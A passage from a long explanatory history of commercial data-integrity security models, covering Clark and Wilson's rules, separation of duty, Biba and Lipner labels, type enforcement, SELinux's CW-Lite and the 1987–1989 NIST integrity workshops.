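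Clark and Wilson's remedy was more separation of duty. They wanted two people to take part in registering each user, and every account to be tied to a unique identification of its owner. They acknowledged that this identification could fail, since some people obtain several passports or Social Security numbers. It might also invade people's privacy, because a computer that can identify someone with certainty can combine records about them from many places.

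They thought that a system could enforce part of the principle through what they called a "partition model." The model assigns users to four groups, those who may order goods, receive them, approve invoices or make payments, and no user may belong to more than one group. The system would make this check mandatory, while people would judge matters such as conflicting motives.

Somebody would have to give the system a list of the procedures that together make up a purchase. Clark and Wilson noted that such lists are much more complicated than a security label on a file, so people are more likely to get them wrong. They wanted the system to block an action by default if its list was faulty. They also considered a weaker arrangement in which auditors would have tools to inspect the separation of duty but the system would not check it during operation. They preferred to try mandatory enforcement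 first.

*Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) describes the RGL250, a hand-held device that banks were already using to produce codes that authenticated payment instructions. After a clerk typed in the details of a payment, the device required approval from one officer on a "Green" team and one on a "Yellow" team, so two Green officers could not approve a payment together. Each day, managers activated one or two officers from each team, which made collusion harder to arrange.

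The clerks did not have to identify themselves to the device, which broke Clark and Wilson's rule E3. Several thousand units were in use, and auditors accepted them because the officers were responsible for checking the clerks' entries. The device also had the problem with accounts that Clark and Wilson had described. Its manufacturer suggested that a manager in a small branch could also serve as an authorizing officer, which meant giving one person two identities.

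### Static and dynamic separation

The partition model is an example of static separation, which fixes in advance who may perform each kind of step. Nash and Poland thought this too rigid for most offices. They described a purchasing department in which clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorize payment. When invoices pile up, an officer with nothing else to do may enter some of them, and a supervisor may verify an especially complicated one. But the officer never verifies an invoice he entered, and the supervisor never authorizes payment of one she verified.

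Dynamic separation allows for this by taking into account what each person has already done. Under Nash and Poland's version, called object-based separation, a user may perform a transaction on an item only if two conditions hold:

- The user has permission to perform that type of transaction on that item.
- The user has not performed any other transaction on it.

Enforcing separation of duty requires a record of who performed each step. Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, proposed attaching the rules to each item and turning them into a history as people carry out the steps. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, illustrated this with a voucher for a check. The voucher's initial expression requires a clerk to prepare it, a supervisor to approve it and a clerk to issue the check. After Tom prepares the voucher,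 the system replaces "clerk" in the first step with "Tom." After Dick approves it, the system records his name in the second step. The system then refuses to let Tom issue the check but allows another clerk, Harry, to do so. Tom can still issue checks for vouchers that other people prepared.

Requiring a different person for each step works for a voucher because a voucher has only a few steps. An account may have hundreds of debits and credits, and a firm with a few dozen clerks cannot have a different person make each one. Sandhu therefore proposed that people change accounts only as a side effect of processing vouchers, so that the separation on each voucher also protects the account. The system would still record who created the account, and could use this record to stop that person from approving checks drawn on it.

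Dynamic rules depend on knowing which individual is acting. Some participants at the 1987 workshop preferred job functions to names in the access triples. Nash and Poland pointed out that job functions are enough for static separation but not for dynamic separation, because "clerk" does not distinguish Tom from Harry.

Even a flexible rule can stop work. A supervisor who enters an invoice during the lunch break may then find that no other supervisor is available to authorize payment. Nash and Poland warned that people in this position would break the rules, for instance by borrowing a password. They suggested that a clerk could repeat the entry and take responsibility for it in the supervisor's place. Sandhu also wanted to allow the clerk's name to replace the supervisor's without anyone redoing the work. That saves time, but if the clerk doesn't read the invoice before accepting responsibility,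 the supervisor has in effect both entered the invoice and authorized its payment.

According to Sandhu, Clark and Wilson considered dynamic separation so difficult that it should be optional at most in any future integrity standards. Sandhu disagreed and thought it needed only suitable mechanisms. The two designs support his view for forms with a short, known sequence of steps, since the system has to store only a few names on each form.

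Sandhu also considered how to separate duties when programs make the decisions, a question that also applies to AI agents. Sandhu wanted separate programs to prepare, approve and issue a check, with no programmer able to modify all three. Some people had argued that a single program could do all three steps if its programmer did not run it, but then one dishonest programmer could get a fraudulent check issued, which the firm had prevented any one clerk from doing.

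### Separation by role

Listing each person's permissions becomes tedious in a large organization. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) proposed granting permissions to roles, such as teller or pharmacist, and then assigning people to the roles. If Ann moves to the sales department, an administrator only has to change her role. Users cannot pass permissions on to others, so a doctor who can prescribe medicine cannot give that ability to a nurse.

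AR(s) is the role user s is currently acting in, and TA(r) is the set of transactions allowed for role r. The main rule is that s can execute transaction t only if t belongs to TA(AR(s)). Another rule requires s to be authorized for that role.

In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's scheme, a transaction combines a procedure with the data it works on, as in the Clark-Wilson model. They gave the example of a bank teller who enters deposits and an accounting supervisor who corrects them. Both need to read and write the same files, so file permissions alone cannot distinguish their jobs. Ferraiolo and Kuhn also showed that their scheme could reproduce Clark and Wilson's access triples if every user had a separate role, although the administrator would then lose the convenience of grouping users.

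Static separation is easy to check under this scheme because an administrator only has to make sure that nobody holds two conflicting roles. Dynamic separation requires the system to check both the role and the individual's identity. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought the extra work could be worthwhile, since a static rule might cost a business more than the fraud it prevented.

By 1997 the literature contained several versions of dynamic separation. Simon and Zurko (1997) compared them in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* and added one they called history-based separation. The table applies the definitions to a task with two essential steps, creating an order and approving it. It shows what Carla, who normally creates orders, could do if the firm also wanted her to approve some.

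| Type of separation | Approve her own order | Approve a colleague's order | Correct an order she created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static: nobody may hold both roles | No | No | Yes |
| Simple dynamic: nobody may use both roles at once | Yes, after switching roles | Yes, after switching roles | Yes |
| Object-based: nobody may act twice on one item | No | Yes | No |
| Operational: nobody's roles may cover the whole task | No | No | Yes |
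| History-based: nobody may do the whole task on one item | No | Yes | Yes |

Simple dynamic separation does little to prevent this fraud, because Carla can create a false order in the morning, switch roles and approve it in the afternoon. History-based separation fits the office best, but its definition can be too weak for tasks with more steps, because it only forbids one person from doing all of them. In the four-person purchase, it would allow Carla to order the paper, record its delivery and approve the invoice, as long as Ann made the payment. The firm would have to add a rule requiring different people to do those earlier steps.

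### Checking the rules in a large organization

A firm may want to guarantee that no three employees together have all the permissions needed to complete a purchase. A firm with 20 employees would have 1,140 groups of three to check, and a firm with 1,000 would have more than 166 million.

In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (2004), Ninghui Li, Ziad Bizri and Mahesh Tripunitara proved that the general version of this problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the numbers grow. Enforcing a list of conflicting roles is much easier, since the system can check one employee at a time. But they proved that deciding whether such a list guarantees the required number of people is also coNP-complete. They did not think this made conflicting roles a bad mechanism, because a sensitive task usually has few steps and an administrator can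 check the list when setting it up instead of at every payment.

Separation of duties also became part of the US government's own security rules, as control AC-5 in NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of safeguards for federal information systems. AC-5 requires an organization to identify and document the duties it needs to separate and to define access permissions that support the separation. Its guidance recommends that the people who administer access controls not also administer the audit functions, much as Clark and Wilson's rule E4 keeps certifiers from running the programs they certify. AC-5 does not prescribe static or dynamic separation, and each organization chooses which duties to divide. An agency could therefore document a division between ordering and payment and still let one person order goods and record their arrival, which would be enough to make the Northside Paper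 fraud possible.

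## Can military-style labels enforce the commercial rules?

Clark and Wilson's case for separate mechanisms depends on an argument about what labels can express:

1. To protect integrity, a system must let named data change only through named programs. Only PaySupplier, for example, may reduce the cash balance.
2. A lattice model decides whether to allow an access by comparing the label on the data with the label on the user, or on a program running for that user.
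3. A lattice model therefore cannot state which programs may change which data.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. If the firm gave PaySupplier a label that no other program had, comparing labels would single it out just as a name would. In the paper that Katzke and Ruthberg reprinted, Clark and Wilson say more carefully that the lattice model cannot "directly express" the restriction, which leaves open the possibility of expressing it indirectly.

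A mathematical property of lattices makes the argument stronger. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, sets out the conditions that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning laid down for lattice policies. One of them is that permitted flows are transitive, so if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow directly from A to C. Suppose typed input, PaySupplier and the ledger each have one label. The firm wants three things:

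- Information may flow from typed input to PaySupplier.
- Information may flow from PaySupplier to the ledger.
- Information may not flow directly from typed input to the ledger.

The first two conditions and transitivity contradict the third. Any lattice that lets what Ann types reach the ledger through PaySupplier also lets some other program copy it there directly. Sandhu describes the same difficulty in military systems, where a program may have to remove secrets from a document before its release. He says designers usually handle such cases as exceptions to the lattice. Anyone enforcing the commercial rules with labels therefore needs an exception and has to keep it small.

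### Biba's integrity levels

Kenneth Biba of the research company MITRE proposed using labels for integrity ten years before Clark and Wilson wrote. His report for the Air Force, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), described several policies, the best known of which is strict integrity. Let I(x) be the integrity level of x. Under strict integrity, a program s may read data o only if I(s) ≤ I(o), and may write to it only if I(s) ≥ I(o).

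These are the Bell-LaPadula rules with the inequalities reversed. Information can flow only from more reliable places to less reliable ones. If the file of convoy sailing dates has a high integrity level and the canteen clerk's programs have a low one, the clerk can no longer overwrite the dates. Microsoft later used a policy of this kind in Windows Vista, which ran Internet Explorer at a low integrity level by default. An attacker who took over the browser should have been unable to change system files.

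Biba considered a system to have integrity if it could be trusted to follow a well-defined code of behavior. He assumed that someone outside the system had already checked that it did, and the labels were there to stop anyone from corrupting it afterward. He did not claim that they would make a program correct. He compared this with protecting a person by keeping likely attackers away and not hiring them as cooks, which guards against knives and poisoned food but does nothing if the person neglects their own health. Similarly, labels do not correct a mistake in a payment program's arithmetic.

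Sandhu points out that a system that can enforce Bell-LaPadula can also enforce Biba's rules, because an administrator can put low integrity at the top of the lattice. Biba's rules are therefore no better than Bell-LaPadula's for specifying programs, and they are also transitive.

The trouble shows up as soon as Ann types an invoice amount. Her typing has low integrity and the ledger has high integrity. If PaySupplier runs at the high level, it cannot read what she typed. If it runs at the low level, it cannot write to the ledger. Biba's other policies change the problem without solving it:

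- Under the low-water mark policy, a program's level falls to that of the least reliable data it has read. PaySupplier would lose access to the ledger on reading Ann's first entry.
- Under the ring policy, a program may read data at any level. PaySupplier could do its job, but so could any other program running at its level, including a Trojan Horse.

According to lecture notes from Purdue University, the ring policy assumes that programs can process unreliable input correctly, while strict integrity assumes that the input may contaminate them. PaySupplier needs the first assumption, but a firm would not want to make that assumption about every program.

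Biba left the job of moving data from a lower to a higher integrity level to a security officer or a trusted process. Clark and Wilson called that unrealistic because data entry is the most common task of a business system. Parker and Neumann's workshop summary noted that Clark and Wilson's scheme also has two levels of integrity and needs a trusted process to move data from the lower to the higher. Clark and Wilson's model differs from Biba's in that it includes these programs and sets rules for them, such as C5.

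### Lipner's nine labels

In 1982 Lipner tried to describe an ordinary data processing department with labels for both secrecy and integrity. According to Sandhu, the design had three integrity levels, two integrity categories, two confidentiality levels and three confidentiality categories. A label could include any combination of categories, so there were 3 × 2² × 2 × 2³ = 192 possible labels, of which Lipner needed only nine. System programs, for example, had the highest integrity. The audit trail had the highest confidentiality, so every program could add to it but only system managers could read it.

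The labels could keep a programmer who was writing a new payroll program away from the live payroll. They could not enforce the whole policy, so Lipner added other kinds of rules. Users of the live system could run only production programs, those approved for live use. No one could be both an application programmer and a user of the live system. The staff who moved finished programs into live use needed permission to write to lower levels, which the Bell-LaPadula rules forbid.

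Clark and Wilson thought Lipner had come closer than Biba because his design recognized that only approved programs should change live data. They objected that it attached lists of users to programs and to data separately, instead of attaching a list of programs to each data item. Suppose PaySupplier and a program that adjusts stock records are both production programs, and the cash account and the stock file are both production data. An employee allowed to use production programs and production data could run the stock program on the cash account. Lipner's labels don't enforce rule E1, because they separate production from development and the rule requires separating one production program from another.

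More categories could separate them. Lipner's design used only nine of 192 labels, which left plenty available, and two of the replies to Clark and Wilson used this approach. But the transitivity problem would remain, as two engineers had already shown using the example of a printer.

### Boebert and Kain's page labeler

W. E. Boebert of Honeywell and R. Y. Kain of the University of Minnesota published *A Practical Alternative to Hierarchical Integrity Policies* in 1985, two years before Clark and Wilson's paper. They were working on the Secure Ada Target, a machine designed to exceed the Orange Book's A1 grade. The computer had to print each document's classification at the top and bottom of every page.

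A user's program produces unlabeled text, a labeler adds the markings, and an output program sends the labeled pages to the printer. Boebert and Kain wanted to guarantee that only the labeler could produce labeled pages, that nobody could alter them afterward, and that the output program would accept nothing else. They called this arrangement an assured pipeline. They then tried every way of assigning integrity levels to the unlabeled and labeled data.

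If unlabeled text and labeled pages have the same level, the system cannot tell them apart, and a hostile program can remove the markings before printing. If labeled pages have a lower level, the user's program may write down into them, and the output program may read unlabeled text from the level above. Either would bypass the labeler. If labeled pages have a higher level, which seems the natural choice, the labeler has to read low-level data and write high-level data. Strict integrity forbids this, so the labeler must be a trusted process. If the level rises again at the printer, the output program must be trusted too. Boebert and Kain considered a policy that needed an exception at every step impractical.

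Like the labeler, PaySupplier takes unreliable input, performs an important operation on it, and produces data that people rely on.

Boebert and Kain's alternative, type enforcement, has no higher and lower levels. Every data object has a type, every program runs in a domain, and a table lists what each domain may do with each type. For the printer, the table is:

| Domain | Unlabeled text | Labeled pages |
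|---|---|---|
| User's programs | Read and write | No access |
| Labeler | Read | Read and write |
| Output program | No access | Read |

A second table controls which domains may call which others. The user's programs may call the labeler, which may call the output program, but the user's programs may not call the output program directly. Because the entries don't have to follow an order, the tables can allow a flow in two steps while forbidding it in one. An administrator can also fill them in to reproduce strict integrity.

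This made the security argument easier to check. To show that nothing could bypass the labeler, Boebert and Kain had to prove that the hardware enforced the tables, and then only had to read the table above. They still had to prove that the labeler itself looked up the right marking and found the top and bottom of each page. Earlier projects had generally shown that a labeler worked when a program called it, but not that every page had to go through it. Showing that nothing can bypass the labeler corresponds to E1, which forces every change through an approved program. Verifying the labeler corresponds to C2, which requires someone to certify that the program is right.

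### Lee's two labels for each program

Theodore Lee argued in 1987 that label systems could enforce the commercial rules with two modest extensions. The first was to use integrity categories without levels. The second was the partially trusted subject, a running program with two labels instead of one. The view-minimum (v-min) describes the data the program may accept, and the alter-maximum (a-max) describes the data it may change.

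Each label is a set of categories, and ⊆ means "is contained in." Lee's rules are:

- **Write:** program S may write to object O if label(O) ⊆ a-max(S).
- **Read:** program S may read object O if v-min(S) ⊆ label(O) or a-max(S) ⊆ label(O).

For an ordinary program the two labels are the same, and the rules reduce to Biba's. A partially trusted program may accept one kind of data and produce another, but only the kinds its labels specify.

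Suppose Ann works as a cashier. Programs she runs in an ordinary session have {cashier} for both labels, and so do the payment requests she types. The cash account has the label {cash}. PaySupplier has a v-min of {cashier} and an a-max of {cash}.

| Program | Action | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's text editor | Write a payment request | {cashier} ⊆ {cashier} | Allowed |
| Ann's text editor | Change the cash account | {cash} ⊆ {cashier} | Blocked |
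| PaySupplier | Read Ann's request | {cashier} ⊆ {cashier} | Allowed |
| PaySupplier | Read the cash account | {cash} ⊆ {cash} | Allowed |
| PaySupplier | Change the cash account | {cash} ⊆ {cash} | Allowed |
| PaySupplier | Change the stock file | {stock} ⊆ {cash} | Blocked |

Ann can change the cash balance only through PaySupplier, as E1 requires. Lee kept the categories for people's roles separate from those for protected data, so nobody could log on with the right to change the ledger directly. The v-min also specifies the role whose requests PaySupplier accepts. The two labels connect a role, a program and some data, much as an access triple does. The firm could keep Ann from paying head office's bills with the branch's money by registering PaySupplier twice, with different labels for the two offices.

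The scheme becomes awkward when PaySupplier has to reduce payables as well as cash. Changing its a-max to {cash, payables} lets it write to both accounts, but it can no longer read the cash account, because neither {cashier} nor {cash, payables} is contained in {cash}. The firm could put both accounts in a single "ledger" category, but the labels would then no longer distinguish between them. Lee had noticed a related limit: a program could not accept data from cashiers or tellers while refusing it from everyone else. He suggested letting v-min hold several alternative sets, which would also solve the payables problem, but he thought this was becoming complicated and would slow the system down.

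PaySupplier also cannot send Ann confirmation that the payment went through, because her session can read only data whose label includes "cashier" and PaySupplier cannot write such data. Lee acknowledged this and suggested an extra category for messages that everyone could read.

Lee also applied the method to Boebert and Kain's printer and left the reader to confirm that his labels gave the same permissions. The labels reproduce all six entries in the first table but not the second table, which controls who may call whom, and Lee conceded that Boebert would be justified in objecting. The labeler and the output program each need two different labels, so Lee still makes an exception at every step. These exceptions are much narrower than Biba's because a trusted program can break the rules only between the categories on its own labels.

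### Shockley's labels and table

William Shockley of Gemini Computers, which sold a secure operating system kernel called GEMSOS, set out to implement all nine rules. In his design, every protected data item has its own integrity category and its own confidentiality category. The label on the file containing PaySupplier includes the integrity category of every account for which PaySupplier is certified, and this provides the list that E1 requires.

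When Ann starts PaySupplier, the system gives the running copy separate read and write labels that cover only the accounts she will use. The copy can run only program files that carry every integrity category in its write label, so a program that nobody has certified for the cash account cannot run with permission to change it. PaySupplier's file also has its own confidentiality category, which keeps the copy from running any other approved program.

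The labels also separate the people who produce programs from those who use them. A programmer can write new programs but cannot even read the ledger. A certifier can examine a candidate program and install it with a trusted tool, but cannot edit it.

Shockley found that labels were not enough for E2. Suppose PaySupplier is certified for both offices' accounts. Ann uses it to pay head office's bills, and uses a different program, CorrectEntry, on the branch's accounts. Her clearance has to cover both sets of accounts, so the labels would not prevent her from running PaySupplier on the branch's accounts. Shockley proposed keeping the triples in a protected table, which the login software checks before it starts a program. The software would not let her run PaySupplier on the branch's accounts because the table has no entry for that combination of user, program and accounts.

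The other difficulty was that every program that changed protected data had to be trusted. Shockley expected readers to find this "the most disconcerting notion advanced in this paper." He defended it by arguing that the labels limit each program to particular accounts, and that certifiers have already checked what the program does to those accounts.

### Who was right?

Lee and Shockley showed that Clark and Wilson went too far when they wrote that the two sets of mechanisms had no effective overlap. Labels, a mechanism built for the military, can force every change to an account through one approved program and keep that program away from everything else. If PaySupplier had a serious fault, Lee's labels would provide valuable protection by confining the damage to the accounts named in its a-max.

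But neither design is a lattice model in the sense that Clark and Wilson criticized. Lee gave programs two labels so that they could move information in a direction the lattice forbids, and Shockley did the same and added a table of triples. Shockley acknowledged that dividing the rules this way proved little. Drawing on Denning's work, he observed that designers can always split a policy into a part that a lattice enforces and "everything else," which they can leave to trusted programs and extra access restrictions. He was therefore virtually certain to find such a split.

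Military-style labels leave more of the enforcement to trusted programs in a business than in a military system. In a military system these programs can be rare, such as one that an authorized user runs to declassify a document. In a business they include every program that updates the books. If a clerk types −4,000 as a payment and PaySupplier accepts it, every label check succeeds, because PaySupplier is allowed to read the request and change the cash account. Only PaySupplier's own code could have rejected the amount. The trusted program therefore has to enforce the policy, which is close to what Clark and Wilson said.

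Like labels, the triples in Clark and Wilson's own enforcement rules would not catch the mistake, because the rules leave that to the people who certify PaySupplier.

Boebert and Kain explained that labels protect integrity less well than secrecy. Secrecy labels work even if programs are hostile, but integrity labels don't, because a hostile program can corrupt important data whenever it runs with permission to change it. They concluded that integrity levels belong more naturally to programs than to the users who run them, which fits Clark and Wilson's emphasis on naming programs.

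### Different layers of one system

The 1987 workshop's assurance group looked at several secure systems and found that a number of them could enforce the E rules with their built-in controls. Some used integrity categories with trusted programs, some used tables, and some used capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that give a program access to particular objects. The group declared enforcement "a solved problem" and spent the rest of its report on certification.

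That was optimistic. Boebert led the group, and Lee, Shockley and Lipner were members, so it was partly judging its own members' designs, although Clark was a member too. The systems ranged from products on sale to designs on paper. Four years later, *Integrity in Automated Information Systems* (Mayfield, Roskos and colleagues, 1991) still described the implementations it reviewed, including those of Lipner, Boebert and Kain, Lee, and Shockley, as paper studies, and called for demonstrations that the mechanisms worked.

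A business system with no military labels gave better evidence that a computer could enforce the rules. Murray told the workshop about AAS, an IBM application that predated the Clark-Wilson model and, in his view, implemented all nine rules. Its database manager kept a list of the transactions that could change each data item, and its security software kept a list of the transactions each user could run. Murray admitted that two separate lists satisfy E2 only if every user of a transaction may use it on the same data. Where users were allowed different data, the transaction itself looked up the user's department and limited the data accordingly, which put part of the access policy back in the application's code.

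Parker and Neumann reported that people arrived at the workshop disagreeing about whether the Orange Book or the Clark-Wilson model should prevail, but came to see the two as broadly compatible. The Orange Book dealt with the operating system, while the Clark-Wilson model dealt mainly with the applications running on it. Applications still depend on the operating system for protection, and Wilson suggested that his model could help there too, for example by requiring that two people take part in changing the system's configuration.

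Boebert showed the workshop how both could run on one machine. LOCK, which Honeywell was developing with sponsorship from the government's National Computer Security Center, enforced secrecy labels and used type enforcement for integrity. Parker and Neumann observed that LOCK and the designs by Lee and Shockley could all accommodate the triples, but that doing so went beyond what the Orange Book required. A manufacturer could therefore have earned a high grade without providing the triples. After the workshop, Clark and Wilson said they had hoped to make it more likely that a single system would suit both military and commercial users.

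### From type enforcement to CW-Lite

Type enforcement reached ordinary computers through SELinux, a set of mandatory controls for the Linux operating system that grew out of work at the US National Security Agency. An SELinux policy assigns types to programs and files and lists which types of program may access which types of file. Red Hat used it to isolate the servers on one machine, so that an attacker who took over the web server would not automatically control the others.

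A real policy contains so many permissions that an administrator can easily allow a dangerous flow by accident. Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer (2006), in *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications*, give the example of OpenSSH, which lets people log in to a computer over a network. Its configuration file may be protected from ordinary users, but the protection fails if one of them can influence a scheduled job that writes to the file.

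Biba's rules would forbid OpenSSH from reading anything from the network, so it couldn't accept logins. Shankar and colleagues interpret the Clark-Wilson model as allowing untrusted input if the program filters all its inputs and someone verifies that the whole program is correct. They thought this burden was why most widely used systems had no such checks. Their weaker version, CW-Lite, drops the full verification and requires filtering only where untrusted data can arrive.

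CW-Lite holds for a program if every other program that can send it information through an input channel it does not filter has an integrity level at least as high as its own. CW-Lite also requires that important data start out valid and that the system can identify trusted code, for example by a digital fingerprint of the file.

Under CW-Lite, a program's developers mark the places in the code where it opens a channel to untrusted data and filters what comes in. Shankar and colleagues modified SELinux to give each program two sets of permissions. The default set allows data only from trusted programs, and the other, which applies only at the marked places, also allows untrusted data. CW-Lite thus limits the exception to particular input channels, whereas Lee's partially trusted program is trusted as a whole to turn one kind of data into another.

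An administrator then chooses which programs to trust and runs a tool called Gokyo, which searches the policy for unfiltered flows from untrusted programs. Gokyo only has to check direct flows. If information passes from A to B to X to Y, and only X and Y are trusted, the violation is the step from B to X, which Gokyo can find without tracing the whole chain.

With these tools, Shankar and colleagues found and fixed several errors in the default SELinux policies for OpenSSH and for vsftpd, a file transfer server. They also found that some other programs, including the remote login service rlogind, created unsafe flows, and they advised against running these programs on a system that needed the guarantee. Not every unsafe flow lets an attacker in, but the errors were in policies that people were already using, which is stronger evidence of practical value than the 1980s designs had.

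Shankar and colleagues wrote that CW-Lite provides integrity equivalent to Clark and Wilson's, but this is true only of flows between programs. CW-Lite has no access triples and no separation of duty, and Gokyo checks that a filter exists without checking whether it works. If PaySupplier's developers marked the channel for typed amounts and wrote a filter that accepted −4,000, the system would still pass Gokyo's check.

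## What does the model leave to human judgement?

The access triples let a system decide whether Ann may run PaySupplier, but not whether PaySupplier is correct, which depends on the firm's policy. Suppose the firm pays a $4,000 bill early. One version of the program subtracts $4,000 from both cash and payables. Another takes a 2 percent discount, so it subtracts $3,920 from cash and $4,000 from payables, and adds the $80 saving to equity. The books balance either way, but the correct version is the one that matches the firm's agreement with the supplier, which the system's lists do not record.

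In the paper that Katzke and Ruthberg reprinted, Clark and Wilson said a system can ensure that only transformation procedures change constrained data items, but it cannot ensure that those changes are well-formed. They expected people to do most certification by hand, perhaps with some automated help.

Even if the whole policy were written out, a computer could not completely replace human judgement. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its results obey a given rule. A particular program can still be proved to obey the rule, but a person or a tool has to find the proof.

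### Turning judgments into rules

Clark and Wilson wanted to turn requirements hidden in programs, such as a manager's approval before any payment, into rules that the system enforces. Suppose PaySupplier checks for approval, but a programmer later writes PayRefund, which sends money to customers, and forgets the check. The certifiers have to notice the omission themselves, because the requirement appears only in PaySupplier's code. If the system held the rule "no payment before approval," it could stop PayRefund from sending money without approval. Sandhu's voucher expressions later did something similar by attaching the required steps to the voucher instead of the programs.

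The 1987 workshop's group on granularity thought that systems might eventually enforce two of the certification rules, and worried that calling them that would discourage people from trying to automate them. In their comments after the workshop, Clark and Wilson wrote that finding ways to automate the human tasks was probably the most important further contribution anyone could make to the model.

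Someone still has to decide that approval must come before payment, and tell the system that PayRefund counts as a payment. The system can apply those decisions reliably, whether they are good or bad.

### The verdict of the 1987 workshop

According to Parker and Neumann's summary, the 38 specialists at the workshop generally agreed that the model was a useful first approximation that needed much more work. They considered it neither fully consistent nor complete, and thought it only partially met the need for integrity.

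The closing session was harsher, partly because the organizers allowed only negative comments. When someone proposed calling the model "a coherent and useful foundation," participants rejected even that conclusion. The granularity group had been much more positive and had found no flaw that invalidated the model.

One complaint in the closing session was that nobody had produced a significant example to show that the model was viable. Murray's account of IBM's AAS had described the rules at work in a real business but had not proved that the system's data always stayed valid.

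Boebert's group on assurance wanted that kind of proof, but doubted that the induction argument was sound for anything but "toy systems." An audience member replied that Boeing 747s fly without formal verification. Parker and Neumann noted that the 747 had gone through checks similar in concept to formal ones and probably would not fly without them.

The group also thought that certifiers needed a clear boundary around the system they were examining, and that Clark and Wilson's rules made it hard to draw one. Suppose the ledger correctly shows $46,000 in cash, but an uncertified program displays it to the manager as $64,000. The manager may then approve a purchase the firm cannot afford, even though every CDI is valid. The display program therefore belongs inside the boundary. Other important steps, such as an auditor's letters to a bank's customers, fall outside any boundary a computer could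 enforce.

The system may also change during certification. A firm might require one signature on checks under $1,000 and two on larger ones, so the steps depend on the amount. A reorganization can change who is responsible for each step. The number of parts can be a problem even when nothing changes. Members of the group heard that very simple applications on LOCK, Honeywell's secure system, needed large numbers of TPs and CDIs.

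When two companies exchange orders and invoices electronically, each can certify its own programs but has no authority over the other's. Boebert's group thought that Clark and Wilson had assumed a single certifying authority, and that their scheme might be completely inadequate without one.

### Two correct procedures that break a rule

Boebert's group asked whether a series of well-formed transactions is itself well formed. The group considered combining the parts the riskiest step in building any system, because software projects usually fail when parts that work separately do not work together.

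Suppose a firm requires a manager's approval for any purchase over $5,000. Its PaySupplier procedure enforces this by refusing to pay unapproved invoices over $5,000. The firm later adds SplitInvoice for orders that arrive in several deliveries. This procedure replaces one invoice with smaller ones that add up to the same amount. Ann then uses both procedures on an unapproved $8,000 invoice.

| Step | Unpaid invoices | Total paid without approval |
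|---|---|---|
| Start | One for $8,000 | $0 |
| Ann runs SplitInvoice | Two for $4,000 | $0 |
| Ann runs PaySupplier | One for $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Ann runs PaySupplier again | None | $8,000 |

Ann can spend $8,000 on one purchase without a manager's approval by using SplitInvoice to divide the invoice into parts of $5,000 or less, which PaySupplier then pays. The books balance throughout, and both procedures do what their certifiers approved. SplitInvoice keeps the total the same, and PaySupplier never pays an unapproved invoice over $5,000.

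The induction argument still holds despite this example because it requires a definition of "valid" that covers every condition. PaySupplier's certifiers had assumed that each purchase has one invoice. If they had written that down as a condition, SplitInvoice would have failed certification. They could also have applied the $5,000 limit to the purchase instead of the invoice, which would have required PaySupplier to add up earlier payments.

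Either solution works once someone notices the assumption. Certifiers may have to examine procedures in combination to find unwritten assumptions. A system with 100 procedures has 4,950 pairs, and some problems will appear only when three or more procedures run in sequence.

### Choosing the right repair

Procedures that repair a ledger, the "correcting TPs" that the workshop proposed, need a different kind of judgment. Suppose the ledger shows $46,000 in cash, $12,000 in payables and $38,000 in equity, so it is out of balance by $4,000. Any of these changes would balance it:

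- Raise cash to $50,000, if someone mistyped the balance.
- Reduce payables to $8,000, if the firm paid a supplier and recorded only the cash side.
- Reduce equity to $34,000, if someone stole the money.

A program can find all three, but only an investigation can establish which one is true. The workshop's auditing group wanted people to make such adjustments only through regular or special TPs. This would control who can correct the ledger and would record each change, but an authorized person could still choose the wrong correction.

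### Courtney's objection

Robert Courtney, the early critic of the Orange Book, doubted that anyone could write a general integrity policy. In comments that Katzke and Ruthberg included in their report, he argued that the integrity of data depends on what the data is used for. He gave the example of a local telephone number. Someone who wants to know roughly where a person lives needs only the first three digits to be correct, but someone who wants to call that person needs every digit to be correct.

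Courtney thought a general policy could require only that data be good enough for its purpose, which gives little guidance. He could not imagine a policy specific enough for manufacturers to build into their products at reasonable cost, yet broad enough to suit all the uses of a general-purpose computer. He also warned that customers had invested billions of dollars in existing programs and would reject any approach that made them obsolete.

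The follow-up workshop in January 1989 gave him some support. According to Ruthberg and Polk, its group on applications could not find a policy that was both specific enough to be useful and general enough to cover the applications it was considering. But the telecommunications group did write one, which required data to arrive unchanged from a known class of source, with an acceptable degree of confidence. A general policy is easier to write for a network because its users mostly want the same thing, which is to receive what the sender sent. A payroll program, however, is supposed to change data, and the correct changes depend on the employer.

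In their published comments, Clark and Wilson conceded part of Courtney's point, though they did not answer him by name. They acknowledged that some readers expected a "model" to be more complete than theirs. They also reported a suggestion that "framework" might be a better word, because their rules combined the functions of particular applications with enforcement by the system.

A framework like Clark-Wilson avoids much of Courtney's objection. A manufacturer can build a system that stores access triples and blocks any access they don't list, without knowing how many digits of a telephone number matter. The customer decides what counts as valid data and certifies programs against that definition. The objection still applies to any product that claims to provide integrity by itself, because a customer could list badly written programs in the triples.

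Clark and Wilson also conceded that their approach might work best only where people can compare data with something outside the computer. Nobody can do this for a weather or election forecast when it is made, and ordinary accounts contain forecasts too. Suppose customers owe a firm $12,000 and the firm expects never to collect 5 percent of it, so it records an expected loss of $600. An IVP can confirm that 5 percent of $12,000 is $600, and an auditor can confirm that the customers owe the money. Neither can confirm the 5 percent until the customers have paid or failed to pay, and by then the firm may have made decisions based on it.

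### What happened to the commercial Orange Book?

Clark and Wilson had hoped for a commercial counterpart to the Orange Book, with its own rating levels. They expected existing packages such as RACF to fall short of the new criteria, which would give manufacturers a reason to improve them. After the first workshop, Stuart Katzke of the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) set out a plan to test prototypes, agree on a policy and possibly turn it into a national standard.

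Boebert's group had urged standards bodies to wait until people had considerable experience with the rules. The 66 participants in the 1989 workshop could not agree on a definition of integrity. Ruthberg and Polk recorded "definite opposition" to writing an Orange Book for integrity because it would be premature. The operating systems group preferred to start with guidelines and leave formal criteria until someone had built suitable demonstration systems.

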